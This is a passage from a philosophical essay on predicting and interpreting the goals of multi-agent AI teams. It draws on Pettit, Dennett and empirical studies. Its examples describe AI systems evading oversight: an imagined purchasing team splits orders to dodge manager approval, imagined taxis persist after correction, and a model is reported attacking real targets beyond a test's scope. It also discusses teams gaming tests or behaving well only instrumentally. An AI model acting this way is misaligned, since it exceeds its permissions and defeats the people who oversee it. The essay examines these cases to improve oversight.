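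The designers of a swarm may specify little more than a task, a shared workspace and permission for any agent to message any other. Most researchers decide in advance which agents can communicate and then measure how well the team does. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), an experiment on AI agents that write software, instead let any agent message any other and studied the pattern of messages that emerged. Nobody could have predicted that pattern from the design alone, because the design allowed every pattern.

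We can still learn a swarm's limits from its design. If none of the agents has access to the company's bank account, we can predict that the swarm won't make a payment, at least while the access controls work. To predict what it will do within those limits, we can start with the goals of the individual agents, as we did with the five hundred crawlers.

### How well does the design predict performance?

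Engineers have studied how design affects a team's success much more than how it affects what the team tries to do. Kim and colleagues found that the best design depends heavily on the task. These are the average success rates on four of their six sets of tasks:

| Task | One agent | Team with a central coordinator | Team of peers who debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
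| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The division of labour explains the extremes. In the financial tasks, one agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator could combine their findings. In a Minecraft task, one agent looked up a recipe and another checked the supplies. A single agent could have done the whole job in three short steps, so the team used part of its budget on unnecessary messages.

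Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula to their results and tested it on combinations of model, task and design that they had held back. It correctly predicted the best of the five designs 87% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 54% for a rule based only on the model's ability. But the formula was much worse at predicting the actual scores, accounting for only about 37% of their variation. The model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36% by themselves, and adding measures of how the agents coordinated raised this to just 36.3%.

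The formula is closer to a statistical model that uses some facts about the design than to strict prediction from the design stance. Its measures of coordination, such as how many messages the agents exchanged, came from records of what the systems had done. The formula also wasn't compared with predictions based on goals, so its success doesn't show that those would have been less accurate.

Anthropic reports that its team of research agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own test. Much of that gain may have come from extra computation, measured in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. On a web browsing test, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance, and Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. When Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal budgets on a related browsing test,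 a central coordinator improved the results by only 0.2%. The models and tests were different, but the comparison fits Anthropic's explanation that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. A team's budget may therefore predict its success better than its structure does.

Later work confirms that the arrangement of the agents can matter a great deal. In large groups, Orogat and colleagues saw success at coordination tasks fall from above 90% to below 30% when the pattern of communication didn't suit the task. They ran most configurations only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. They also timed several systems answering "What is 2+2?" A direct call to the model took about half a second, while Concordia, a system in which agents act through a simulated environment, took 30.6 seconds. A stripped-down system with the same basic design also took about half a second,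 so the simulated environment alone doesn't explain the delay. We therefore need to know how a system was built as well as what type of design it has.

Results about team size also depend on what we want to predict. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Kim and colleagues looked at success instead, and found that teams using one of Google's weaker models did best with seven agents, while teams of debating peers using a stronger one did best with fewer. An engineer who replaces the model may therefore have to work out the best team size again, even if she changes nothing in the written part.

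### Scripted cooperation

Some computer scientists doubt that most of these systems should be called "multi-agent". Research on multi-agent systems is decades older than language models, and Emanuele La Malfa, Gabriele La Malfa and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025) that much recent work uses the field's vocabulary without following its principles. They think many systems built from language models lack autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment. In slides about the paper, La Malfa and colleagues say the agents' cooperation is often scripted, when it should come from abilities such as negotiating and reasoning about what others intend. The agents also typically take turns, so none has to deal with others acting while it is still thinking.

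This position paper makes a claim about many systems, but not all. If it is right, the design stance should work well on those systems. When a program decides who speaks next and what each agent receives, an engineer can predict the course of a "discussion" from the program, though not the content of the remarks. This would be harder if the agents could refuse a task, bargain over it or pass it to someone else.

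But a team can fall short of this standard and still be a group agent, because the standard mostly concerns the members and how they deal with one another. Pettit counts a beehive as an agent even though bees don't negotiate contracts. Conversely, traders in a market are autonomous and bargain with one another, but the market may have no goals.

### If we have the plans, why talk about goals?

A critic might say that once we know a system's design, attributing goals to it explains nothing more. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, make a related objection about language models themselves. They point out that a language model works by transforming large arrays of numbers. Words like "belief" and "planning" add no mathematical detail to a description of that process and may hide how it works.

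Describing a system's goals adds no mechanical detail, but the same was true of the chess computer. Its opponent needed to know where the queen was going, and she could work that out without any account of the circuits. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that looking only at an AI system's low-level algorithms would fail to capture what it can do as an agent. He adds that people's cells are mindless mechanisms too, and we don't conclude that people have no goals. List is discussing single AI systems, so extending his argument to teams relies on analogy.

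The critic can reply that the team, unlike a person, was built from an engineer's plan. The engineer doesn't need to guess the team's purpose, because she chose it. But someone who assumed that such a system would work as planned would often be wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports failure rates between 41% and 87% for these systems in real use, and attributes most of the failures to faulty coordination.

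Suppose a company has an AI team that orders office equipment, and its software holds back any order over $500 until a manager approves it. The designer expects the team to send large orders to the manager. Instead, the team splits a request for eight $100 chairs into two orders of four. When the company blocks repeat orders to the same supplier on the same day, the team buys half the chairs from a different supplier. The software has worked, since no order over $500 has gone through without approval, but predicting from the designer's purpose would have misled us about what the team would do. We can predict the team better by supposing that it wants to get equipment without waiting for approval. We would then also expect it to find a way around the next obstacle.

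This example is imaginary, but it shows why goals can still help us predict a system whose design we know. Design-stance prediction is weakest where a system departs from its design, and some departures make sense only in light of a goal. Goals don't help explain other departures. Suppose the team orders the same four chairs twice because it lost the first confirmation. It has departed from its design again, but no sensible goal would have led us to expect eight chairs when someone asked for four. An engineer who knew how the software handled lost messages could have predicted the duplicate order.

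Attributing goals to a system can even make our predictions worse. Orogat and colleagues tested a system that asked a model to write a plan in a strict format before answering a question. Accuracy fell by as much as 32 percentage points because the model got the format wrong, not because it reasoned badly. A forecaster who asked what a competent problem-solver would do would have missed this drop. The result supports Gardner and Baulin's worry about misleading language, at least for people who stop looking at the mechanism once they have identified a goal.

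### When to switch

These cases suggest a rule for choosing a stance:

1. Use the written part of the system to work out what has to happen and what can't happen.
2. Where a trained model chooses among the remaining options, predict from goals. Start with the goals of the member that makes the choice, and ascribe a goal to the team only if that brings a predictive gain.
3. When a prediction fails, see whether the surprises have a common result. If the team keeps reaching the same end by new means, revise the goal. If the surprises serve no end, look for a fault in the design or the hardware.

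The first two steps work together much as they do in chess. We know from the rules which moves are legal, and we expect the legal moves that help a player win. With the equipment team, we know from the $500 limit that no large order will go through without approval, and we expect small orders because of the team's goal.

The third step needs more than one surprise, because a single split order could be an attempt to avoid the manager, or the first supplier might have had only four chairs in stock. If a wrong guess would be expensive, the engineer can read the team's messages or change the limit to $300 and see whether the orders shrink. She also has to repeat her tests when she replaces a model, because the new one may behave differently under the same written rules.

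The rule is also less useful when a team is much more capable than the person predicting it. Dennett noted that a weak chess player can't reliably find a strong computer's best move, although she can reasonably expect to lose. If the equipment team is far better than we are at finding bargains, we can predict that the chairs will be cheap but not which supplier they will come from.

Engineers can make such teams easier to predict by leaving fewer decisions to the models. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building systems from agents with narrow abilities and permissions, so that people can see what each agent is able to do. They warn that a lead agent with unlimited access would undo this benefit, because the system's behavior would again depend mostly on one powerful model. Even with narrow permissions, people still need to think about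 goals because, as Hyland and colleagues point out, agents can plan and respond strategically to incentives, unlike ordinary software components. A company that limited its equipment team to three approved suppliers would know where every chair came from, but it would still have to watch for split orders.

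## Spokespersons and groups that can be talked to

A company that worries about split orders could ask its equipment team about them. Suppose the manager does, and the lead agent replies, "We won't split orders to stay under the limit." If a human purchasing department had sent this reply, she would probably stop checking every receipt. Whether she can stop checking here depends on what kind of statement the reply is and whether the other agents will act on it.

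### Reports, avowals and promises

Suppose Nadia tells her neighbour Tom she intends to come to his concert on Saturday, then stays at home. Pettit describes two excuses that could save her reputation for honesty. She could say she misread her own mind, perhaps because she caught Tom's enthusiasm and mistook it for an intention. Or she could say she did intend to come but later changed her mind.

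What she said to Tom determines which of these excuses she can use:

| What Nadia did | "I misread my own mind" | "I changed my mind" |
|---|---|---|
| Reported her intention | Available | Available |
| Avowed it | Ruled out | Available |
| Promised to come | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Someone reporting on her own mind can misread the evidence, just as she can when reporting on someone else's. An avowal or a promise (Pettit's term is "pledge") is more credible because the speaker has fewer excuses available if she lets the listener down. If she breaks a promise, she can still offer excuses that aren't about her mind, such as a cancelled train.

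Groups make such statements too. When the committee of a village choir announces that the choir will sing at the school in December, the announcement itself gives the choir that intention, because the members have agreed to go along with the committee. If the choir doesn't turn up, the committee can't say that it misread the evidence about what the choir intended, because it wasn't relying on any. Pettit concludes that when a group's authorised voice states the group's attitudes, the statement is always at least an avowal.

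This conclusion needs a qualification for groups whose spokesperson doesn't make the decisions. If the choir's secretary misreads the minutes and gives the school the wrong date, the choir can fairly say that the letter misstated its intention, because the committee's decisions settle what the choir intends and the secretary only passes them on. But if the choir blamed its secretary every winter, people would stop believing its letters, so it has a reason to stand by what the secretary says when it can.

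A group can also make promises, because it may gain more from being reliable than from being free to reconsider. The choir, for example, wants the school to invite it back. Pettit adds that a group can promise only to keep its intentions, not its beliefs or desires. The choir can't promise to go on believing that the school hall holds 200 people, because someone might count the seats and find a different number.

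A group can commit itself without saying anything. Everyone expects a choir to return the sheet music it borrows, and on Pettit's account a group that doesn't object to such an expectation has in effect promised to meet it. The equipment team may therefore have broken its word by splitting orders even if nobody asked it for a promise, as long as it could have known what the manager expected and could have objected.

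### Living up to the spokesperson's words

A group is conversable if we can talk with it and it can give its word and be held to it. Pettit's 2014 essay *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* defends a positive and a negative thesis about conversability. The positive thesis is that a group shows itself to be an agent when its members live up to what its spokespersons say in its name.

A spokesperson can be a person, a committee or a procedure such as the straw vote. Pettit takes the simplest case from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. A company of merchants lets one person state its aims and view of the world, and the members act accordingly. That person can direct every move, or can set routines and step in only when something goes wrong.

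When a group does what it announced, this is good evidence of agency, partly because the announcement came first. An interpreter who ascribes a goal after watching what a group does can choose one that fits, as with the lectern. But suppose a choir says in September that it will sing six carols in December. Over the next three months, thirty people learn the carols, someone hires a van for the piano, and two altos cover for a third who has lost her voice. The choir could easily have failed to do what it announced, so its success is some evidence of agency.

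Pettit contrasts groups like this with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. The strangers act together, but nothing about how they are organised settles what they would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff, so we could only guess what plan such helpful people would have made. But if snow closes the school, the choir's committee can decide what the choir will do instead, and we can ask it.

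The positive thesis allows for some failures. Pettit expects people and groups to break their word sometimes, and to own up and apologise when they have no excuse. A choir that misses one concert and makes up for it is still conversable. But if its announcements had nothing to do with what its members did, it wouldn't be conversable, no matter how well written they were. The positive thesis therefore requires more than interpretable speech, which we considered earlier as a way to exclude lecterns.

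An interpretivist can accept all this, since a group's statements are part of its behaviour. We also have to interpret the group to find out what it thinks about matters its spokesperson hasn't mentioned. If the choir's committee has said that the choir sings only where there is a piano and that the hospital has none, we don't need a further announcement to expect the choir to turn down the hospital. Pettit makes the same point, and adds that when a spokesperson leaves the details to routines, we can infer the group's more specific attitudes from its behaviour.

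### Traffic that blocks an ambulance

Pettit's negative thesis is harder for interpretivists to accept. He claims that impersonal evidence, meaning what we can observe about a group without relying on its word, is never enough to show that the group is an agent. Tollefsen predicted Ford's discount without considering anything Ford had said. If Pettit is right, no number of such predictions would show that Ford is an agent.

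His example is traffic that blocks an ambulance. From a helicopter, it might look as if the traffic wanted to stop the ambulance from reaching the hospital. Pettit's argument is a dilemma about what explains this pattern:

1. Perhaps the drivers' independent attitudes explain it. They all want to get home, and each moves into any gap that opens. We then have no reason to ascribe a goal to the traffic.
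2. Perhaps those attitudes don't explain it. Suppose drivers who were nearly home turn round and cross the city to get in front of the ambulance. We could explain this only by a shared commitment to stopping it. But then we are supposing that the drivers have given one another their word, and we would have to see whether they live up to it.

The second half of the dilemma relies on an assumption about people that Pettit explains in his later work. A flock of birds may find food because each bird automatically heads for any food it sees and keeps close to its neighbours. Pettit assumes that no such mechanism could make human beings into a group agent without their knowing it. We regard what we do for a group as our own action, which we may have to justify, so we have to go along with the group knowingly.

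The dilemma is a good argument against ascribing goals to traffic, but "never" seems too strong. Suppose four building firms bid for a town's school contracts. Each firm wins every fourth contract, and the losing bids are always about 5% higher. An auditor who had never heard from any of the firms could be almost certain they had an agreement. Pettit could reply that an agreement doesn't make a group agent, any more than the chain on the beach does. But suppose a fifth firm starts bidding. One of the four undercuts it at a loss, and the other three cover their partner's loss by overpaying for its bricks. When the town switches to sealed bids, the four find another way to take turns.

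The auditor can presumably know whether this ring is an agent before it issues a statement. She may well be inferring that the firms talk to one another and keep their word, so Pettit could be right about what makes the ring an agent, but he would still be wrong about what evidence could show that it is one.

### Agents that never gave their word

The second half of the dilemma also assumes that a group's members have independent attitudes, so they need a commitment to align them. AI agents may have no such attitudes. An engineer can write the group's goal into every agent's prompt, or can train the agents together and reward them only for the group's results. Either way, the agents can serve the goal without having agreed to anything.

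Suppose a company trains 200 driverless taxis in a simulation and rewards them according to the whole fleet's fares. On the road, two or three of them always block the lane outside the station, keeping rival cabs out while the rest pick up passengers. If the police tow one away, another takes its place. When the station opens a new entrance, the blockers move there.

A taxi that stands in the lane all day carries no passengers, and we can suppose that this serves no goal of its own. None of the taxis made a commitment either. Their training explains the pattern, a possibility that Pettit's dilemma leaves out. The way the fleet adapts to the new entrance is fairly good evidence that the fleet has a goal, even though nobody can ask it anything.

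Pettit's view that a beehive is an agent supports this verdict. Since nobody has talked to a hive, he must think that impersonal evidence is sometimes enough, and the negative thesis can apply only to groups of people. AI agents fall between bees and people. Training gives them dispositions without their consent, somewhat as evolution does for bees, but many can also discuss a task and decline it.

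Pettit could answer that the taxi company gave its word and that the taxis are its tools. That is plausible if the managers wanted to block the lane. But suppose they learn about the blocking from a newspaper and promise the city that it will stop. After every correction, the taxis find a new way to keep rivals out. The fleet is then pursuing a goal that the company has disowned, and the company's word is no guide to what the fleet will do.

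If the company had instead written "maximise the fleet's fares" into each taxi's prompt, each taxi's own goal might explain what it did. This case would be closer to the first half of the dilemma, except that the taxis' goals wouldn't be independent of the group's. We would have to find out whether ascribing the goal to the fleet as well improved our predictions.

The gap in the dilemma doesn't depend on the imaginary taxis or the analogy with bees, because an assumption about how humans come to act together need not hold for agents that engineers build and train.

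Talking to a group is also weaker evidence when its members are language models, because a model can write a fluent promise to almost anyone who asks for one. On Pettit's account, we believe a promise because the speaker has something to lose by breaking it. A choir that breaks its promise, for example, could lose its next invitation. An instance that shuts down and keeps no memory has no reputation to protect, although the company that runs it does. We therefore have little reason to believe an AI team's promise until we have seen the team keep others.

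### Who speaks for an AI team?

It may not be obvious whose promise counts as an AI team's promise. Suppose a team of AI agents is organising a book festival. A lead agent assigns the work, one worker schedules the events, another books travel, and a third answers the public. They share a written plan, and every evening a separate program summarises the day's messages for the director. The director has promised the church next door that there will be no events on Sunday morning, and she wants the team to promise not to schedule any.

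The lead agent most resembles Hobbes's spokesperson, but only if the workers act on what it tells outsiders. If it assures the director that Sunday morning is free and sends nothing to the scheduler, it is only expressing a hope. The evening summary is a report, so a statement in it that the team intends to keep Sunday morning free may be wrong because the program misread the messages, and the first of Nadia's two excuses is still available. The summary would have more authority if the agents read it every morning and treated it as an instruction.

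The shared plan may have more authority than either of them, if every agent checks it before acting. It resembles the artificial voice that Pettit thinks members can construct when no single person speaks for them. But a document can't answer questions, so some agent would have to consult it and reply to the director on the team's behalf.

Pettit's account suggests three tests of whether something speaks for the team:

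1. Do the members act on what it says?
2. Do the team's other spokespersons say the same?
3. When the team breaks its word, does it put things right?

To test the lead agent's authority, the director needs to ask for something the team wouldn't have done anyway. An engineer could save the team's state and restart it from there many times. In half the runs, the director would ask the lead agent to commit to a free Sunday morning, and in the other half she wouldn't mention Sunday. If the scheduler books events on Sunday morning equally often in both halves, the lead agent's word has no authority over the scheduler.

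A team can easily pass the second test for the wrong reason. If its agents are instances of one model, they may all say that the festival values quiet Sundays because the model would say so about any festival. It is better to ask them separately about something only this team's decisions could settle, such as whether a particular poet reads before or after lunch. If their answers differ, the team can still pass by noticing the conflict and settling on one answer, as a university does when two officials have given a student different deadlines.

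The third test is how the team responds when someone finds a puppet show on the programme for ten o'clock on Sunday. An apology proves little, because language models apologise readily. The director should check whether the team moves the show, tells ticket holders and keeps the following Sunday free. She should also look at how the lead agent explains the mistake. "The scheduler did it" may be true, but if the lead agent says this after every failure, it was never speaking for the scheduler.

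A team can pass these tests on some subjects and fail them on others. For example, it may reliably keep its word about the timetable but not about spending, which nobody in it controls. Passing also doesn't show that the team has attitudes distinct from its lead agent's, since a group that obeyed a dictator would pass too.

### When words and deeds come apart

The published evidence bears on these tests only indirectly. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined more than 1,600 records of AI teams at work, from seven systems that ran on models such as GPT-4o. They studied 150 of the records closely to work out a classification, which has 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

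| Category | What goes wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Unclear tasks or roles, missing constraints | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Breakdowns in communication, conflicting objectives | 32.3% |
| Checking the work | Missing or inadequate checks | 23.5% |

The second category matters most for spokespersons, since a worker can't keep a promise that nobody has told it about. One of the 14 kinds of failure, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, accounted for 13.2% of the failures. This kind doesn't include workers ignoring a spokesperson, but a team will struggle to keep its promises if its members state one plan and carry out another.

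In one of the systems, which imitates a software company, Cemri and colleagues gave the agent acting as chief executive the final say, and the system's success rate rose by 9.4%. They measured whether the software worked, so this is only weak evidence that a team with a clear authority would also be better at keeping promises.

The shares in the table are rough, because an AI model did most of the labelling. *MAESTRO* (2026), another study of such teams, compared several AI judges and found that they could disagree about which failure had occurred even with the same inputs and definitions. The 13.2% is also a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents act against their own reasoning overall, and newer models may do so more or less often. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that we can't use the classification to infer from a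 system's design which of the 14 failures it is most likely to have, so the festival's director would have to test her own team to find out.

More recent evidence concerns a single model rather than a group. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI (2026) calls the incident serious, although it caused no real-world harm.

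In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then put the model into simulated versions of the test. It often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

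The model had said that the act would harm people, which is not the same as promising not to do it. But we would normally expect someone who calls an act harmful to be less willing to do it, and here that expectation was a poor guide to the model's conduct. A director who questions a spokesperson is in a similar position to the researchers. She questions one instance outside the work and hopes to learn what other instances will do during a task. If a model's answers don't reliably predict its own conduct, using the same model for the spokesperson and the workers won't make the spokesperson's word reliable. This inference from single models to groups would need to be tested on real teams.

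In its reasoning, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Unlike both of Nadia's excuses, this one concerns a mistake about the world, not about the speaker's mind, and such a mistake can be honest. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence that a model doesn't reliably act as intended, even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. Similarly, if a builder misses every deadline, we stop relying on his dates, even if he sincerely persuades himself each time that the date was only a suggestion. The festival's director should do the same if her team keeps finding reasons why Sunday morning doesn't count.

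## Rival interpretations of what a group wants

The festival director could explain the events on Sunday morning in two ways. Her team may want to fill the programme and be looking for excuses to break its promise, or it may want to keep the promise but be bad at reading calendars, and a better calendar would help only in the second case.

Cases like this raise a special problem for interpretivists, who hold that a team has whatever goals the best interpretation ascribes to it. If two interpretations are equally good, it isn't clear what the team wants, or even whether the question has an answer.

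The indeterminacy of interpretation is the situation in which rival ascriptions of beliefs and goals fit all the evidence equally well. It is easy to confuse with ordinary ignorance. Suppose an AI coding team has repaired sixty faults in an online shop's software, and each repair also made a failing test pass. We can't tell from this record whether the team wants to fix bugs or to make tests pass. There are several possible reasons:

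- We haven't looked. The two goals would lead to different behaviour in some situation, but nobody has put the team in it yet.
- We can no longer look. The company has deleted the team and all its records. The team would have done one thing or the other in that situation, but no evidence will ever show which.
- There is nothing to find. Everything the team did, and everything it would have done, fits both goals equally well. An interpretivist then has to say that there is no fact about which goal it had.

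### Rabbit parts and temperature scales

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that there is often no fact about which translation of a language is correct. In his example, a linguist hears someone cry "Gavagai!" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that she can point at things, ask "Gavagai?" and note whether the speaker agrees. He agrees when she points at a rabbit and disagrees when she points at an owl, so "rabbit" looks like a good translation. But "undetached rabbit part" fits his answers just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also parts attached to it, such as an ear.

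Quine thought that only facts about how speakers are disposed to behave could make a translation right. If those facts fit both translations, neither is the right one, and more skill or better equipment wouldn't help the linguist find one.

Davidson accepted the indeterminacy but thought it harmless. In a passage that Dennett quotes in *Real Patterns*, Davidson compares rival interpretations to temperature scales. The air can be 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature isn't real. Similarly, "the team wants to fix bugs" and "the team wants the software to work" might be two ways of recording the same facts.

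Dennett thinks the analogy is flawed. Temperature scales never disagree about tomorrow's weather, but rival interpretations can disagree about what someone will do next.

### Two interpretations of Ella

To show this, Dennett brings back Brown and Jones, who bet on black and white dots, and has them bet on the behaviour of a woman called Ella. Their interpretations agree in outline but simplify her in different ways, so Brown and Jones ascribe some different beliefs and desires to her. When their predictions differ, each is sometimes right. Neither can find a pattern in his failures that would help him improve his interpretation.

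Dennett thinks that two such interpretations could remain equally compact and reliable in the long run and still disagree about crucial cases. Brown might predict that Ella will decide to kill herself, while Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett says that even if she does, it doesn't follow that Brown understood her better, because Jones can treat the failure as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster.

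An interpreter can't excuse every failure in this way. Suppose Jones had to claim that Ella thought the gun wasn't loaded because she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then had to explain that belief with another fantasy. Jones's interpretation would no longer be compact, and we could reject it. Dennett claims only that more than one interpretation may survive.

Ella's case differs from the linguist's because "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" lead to the same predictions about what the speaker will say, while Brown's and Jones's interpretations make different predictions and tie only on their total scores. Someone who knew both interpretations could therefore use their disagreements to tell when to be unsure. A tie over hundreds of ordinary cases should not much reassure someone who cares mostly about one crucial case.

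### Every goal fits

Computer scientists face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they write programs to infer what people want from their behaviour. These programs represent a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* notes a classic finding that behaviour generally fits more than one reward function. The constant utility function discussed earlier, which fits even a lamp-post, is an extreme example.

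Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change which action is best. Other ambiguities disappear if we watch an agent in enough different environments. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a worse kind, which arises because real agents make mistakes.

They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner represents all the agent's good sense and all its biases. It turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. A planner and a reward function together explain the agent's behaviour if

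p(R) = π

An observer can see only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof is very short, because we can always choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the rewards are. They also assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so even an observer who can predict everything the agent will do cannot determine its goal from the policy alone.

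All the following accounts of the coding team, for example, imply the same behaviour:

| What the team wants | How it chooses what to do |
|---|---|
| Working software | Mostly sensibly, with some typical mistakes |
| Nothing | By following a routine |
| To do exactly what it does | By taking the action it wants most at each step |
| Not to do what it does | By taking the action it wants least at each step |
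| Broken software | By doing what a mostly sensible team would do if it wanted the opposite |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity can't justify choosing the account on which the team wants working software, though most people would choose it and might defend it as the simplest. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits the team's behaviour perfectly contains enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The accounts on which the team follows a routine, wants to do exactly what it does, or wants not to do it add only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The account on which the team wants broken software is about as simple as the one on which it wants working software,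 because reversing two signs turns one into the other.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the shortest program could produce any explanation we liked. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify exactly how the agent goes wrong. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include this difference.

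An interpretivist can reject most of the silly accounts, because the theorem is about explanations that fit perfectly, whereas Dennett's patterns allow for errors. "It wants working software" is a short description that fits most of the team's behaviour, while an account on which the team wants to do exactly what it does has to list its every action. But "it wants broken software and gets everything backwards" is also short and predicts the team's behaviour just as well. To reject that account, the interpretivist needs the principle of charity. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative" because we can't learn them from observation alone, and they think people must share some of them to understand one another as well as they do.

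Successfully predicting a group's behavior may show that it is an agent without showing what it wants. The principle of charity narrows the choice of interpretations, but it helps less when the rival accounts both describe a fairly rational team. For example, a careless team that wants to fix bugs may behave much like a sufficiently careful team that wants to finish quickly.

### Fix the bug or make the tests pass

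Suppose the coding team has a programmer, a tester and a reviewer, and can read the shop's tests but not change them. A customer complains that three notebooks at £3.33 each cost her £10 instead of £9.99. In each of the team's first sixty jobs, the fault made a test fail. This time all the tests pass, because whoever wrote the test for notebook orders thought the total should be £10.

If the team wants to make the tests pass, it should leave the code alone, but if it wants to fix the bug, it should correct the total, even though this will make a test fail. Leaving the code alone wouldn't yet show that the team cares only about tests, because it may want to fix bugs but believe that the test is right and the customer is wrong.

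The shop's owner therefore has to make sure the team's beliefs are correct before she can test its goal. She tells the team that the total should be £9.99 and that the test contains a mistake. If the team then corrects the total and reports that a test now fails, we can reject the idea that it only wants to make the tests pass.

A third goal is still possible, however. The team may want the owner's approval, and she has just told it what she would approve of. To test for this, she could plant a similar fault in a part of the software that she never looks at, and tell the team that a program will approve anything the team submits.

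| Situation | If it wants to fix the bug | If it wants the tests to pass | If it wants the owner's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault makes a test fail, and the owner checks the repair | Repairs the code | Repairs the code | Repairs the code |
| The test demands £10, and the owner has said that £9.99 is right | Charges £9.99 | Charges £10 | Charges £9.99 |
| A test demands the wrong total, and a program approves everything | Corrects the total | Keeps the wrong total | Has no reason to correct the total |

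If the team passes this test too, it may still want the approval of an imaginary owner who sees everything. But a team with that goal would fix the bugs in almost any situation the real owner cares about, so she has little reason to test for it. As she rules out goals, the remaining ones tend to be harder to tell apart and less important to distinguish.

A serious exception would be a team that fixes bugs only to get access to the shop's payment system, which it wants for some other purpose. It would pass every test until it had that access. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as AI systems become more capable, because a system with other aims may behave well as a means to them. In such a case, the owner might learn more from the team's messages than from another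 planted fault, especially if the team can recognise planted faults.

### Why groups are harder to interpret

With a group, there are more goals to choose from. Suppose the owner told the coding team to fix bugs, but an engineer told the programmer to make the tests pass and told the reviewer to reject any change longer than fifty lines. Properly fixing the notebook bug would take eighty lines. The team instead submits a ten-line change that corrects the total for notebooks but leaves the same bug in the code for pens.

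We could say that the team wants to fix bugs, as the owner asked, and failed because of the reviewer's limit, or that it has adopted the programmer's goal or the reviewer's. We could also ascribe a goal that nobody gave it, such as closing complaints with as little work as possible. We can't rule this out by listing the members' goals, because a group can have a goal that none of its members has, as the actor-critic programs showed. Or perhaps the team has no goal of its own, and the ten lines just result from these instructions interacting.

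The principle of charity is also less help with a team than with a person. If a competent builder kept repairing half of each roof, we would soon suspect that he wanted something other than sound roofs. Poor coordination is a more plausible excuse for an AI team, since Cemri and colleagues found that it often caused such teams to fail. But someone who always blamed coordination could keep ascribing the assigned goal to the team whatever it did. A better test is to remove the reviewer's limit and see whether the team repairs the pens next time. If it does, the limit was probably to blame. If it still repairs only what the customer complained about, it may want to close complaints.

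Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020) add, in *Hybrid collective intentionality*, that to work out what an agent wants, we need to know what evidence it has and which of its movements are actions. People are similar enough that we can usually take this for granted, but it is harder with groups, which differ greatly in structure. Brouwer and colleagues imagine an airline whose aeroplane buyer, Karl, has firm opinions about breakfast cereal. His opinions aren't part of the airline's evidence, but those of Janine, who runs in-flight catering, are. A group's evidence can also come from something with no opinions, such as a taxi company's rain sensor.

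They propose that an ideal interpreter would work out a group's structure, beliefs and desires together, choosing the combination that makes the group most rational, other things being equal. This allows more ties between interpretations. Suppose the tester wrote in its notes that pens had the same fault, and no other agent read the notes. If the notes count as the team's evidence, then the team knew about the pens and didn't care. If they don't count, the team may have wanted to fix every bug and not known about this one. Either interpretation makes the team rational. But if the engineer has saved the team's state, she can restart it, show the note to the programmer and see whether the team repairs the pens.

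### Studies of single models

Published studies of what language models want mostly examine single models. They provide evidence about the possible members of a team, so applying their findings to the team itself relies on analogy.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply interpretivism to language agents, which are language models with added files for observations, goals and plans. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town full of such agents. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked them what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal of a party, little would unify these conversations. They conclude that if interpretivism is true, language agents have beliefs and desires.

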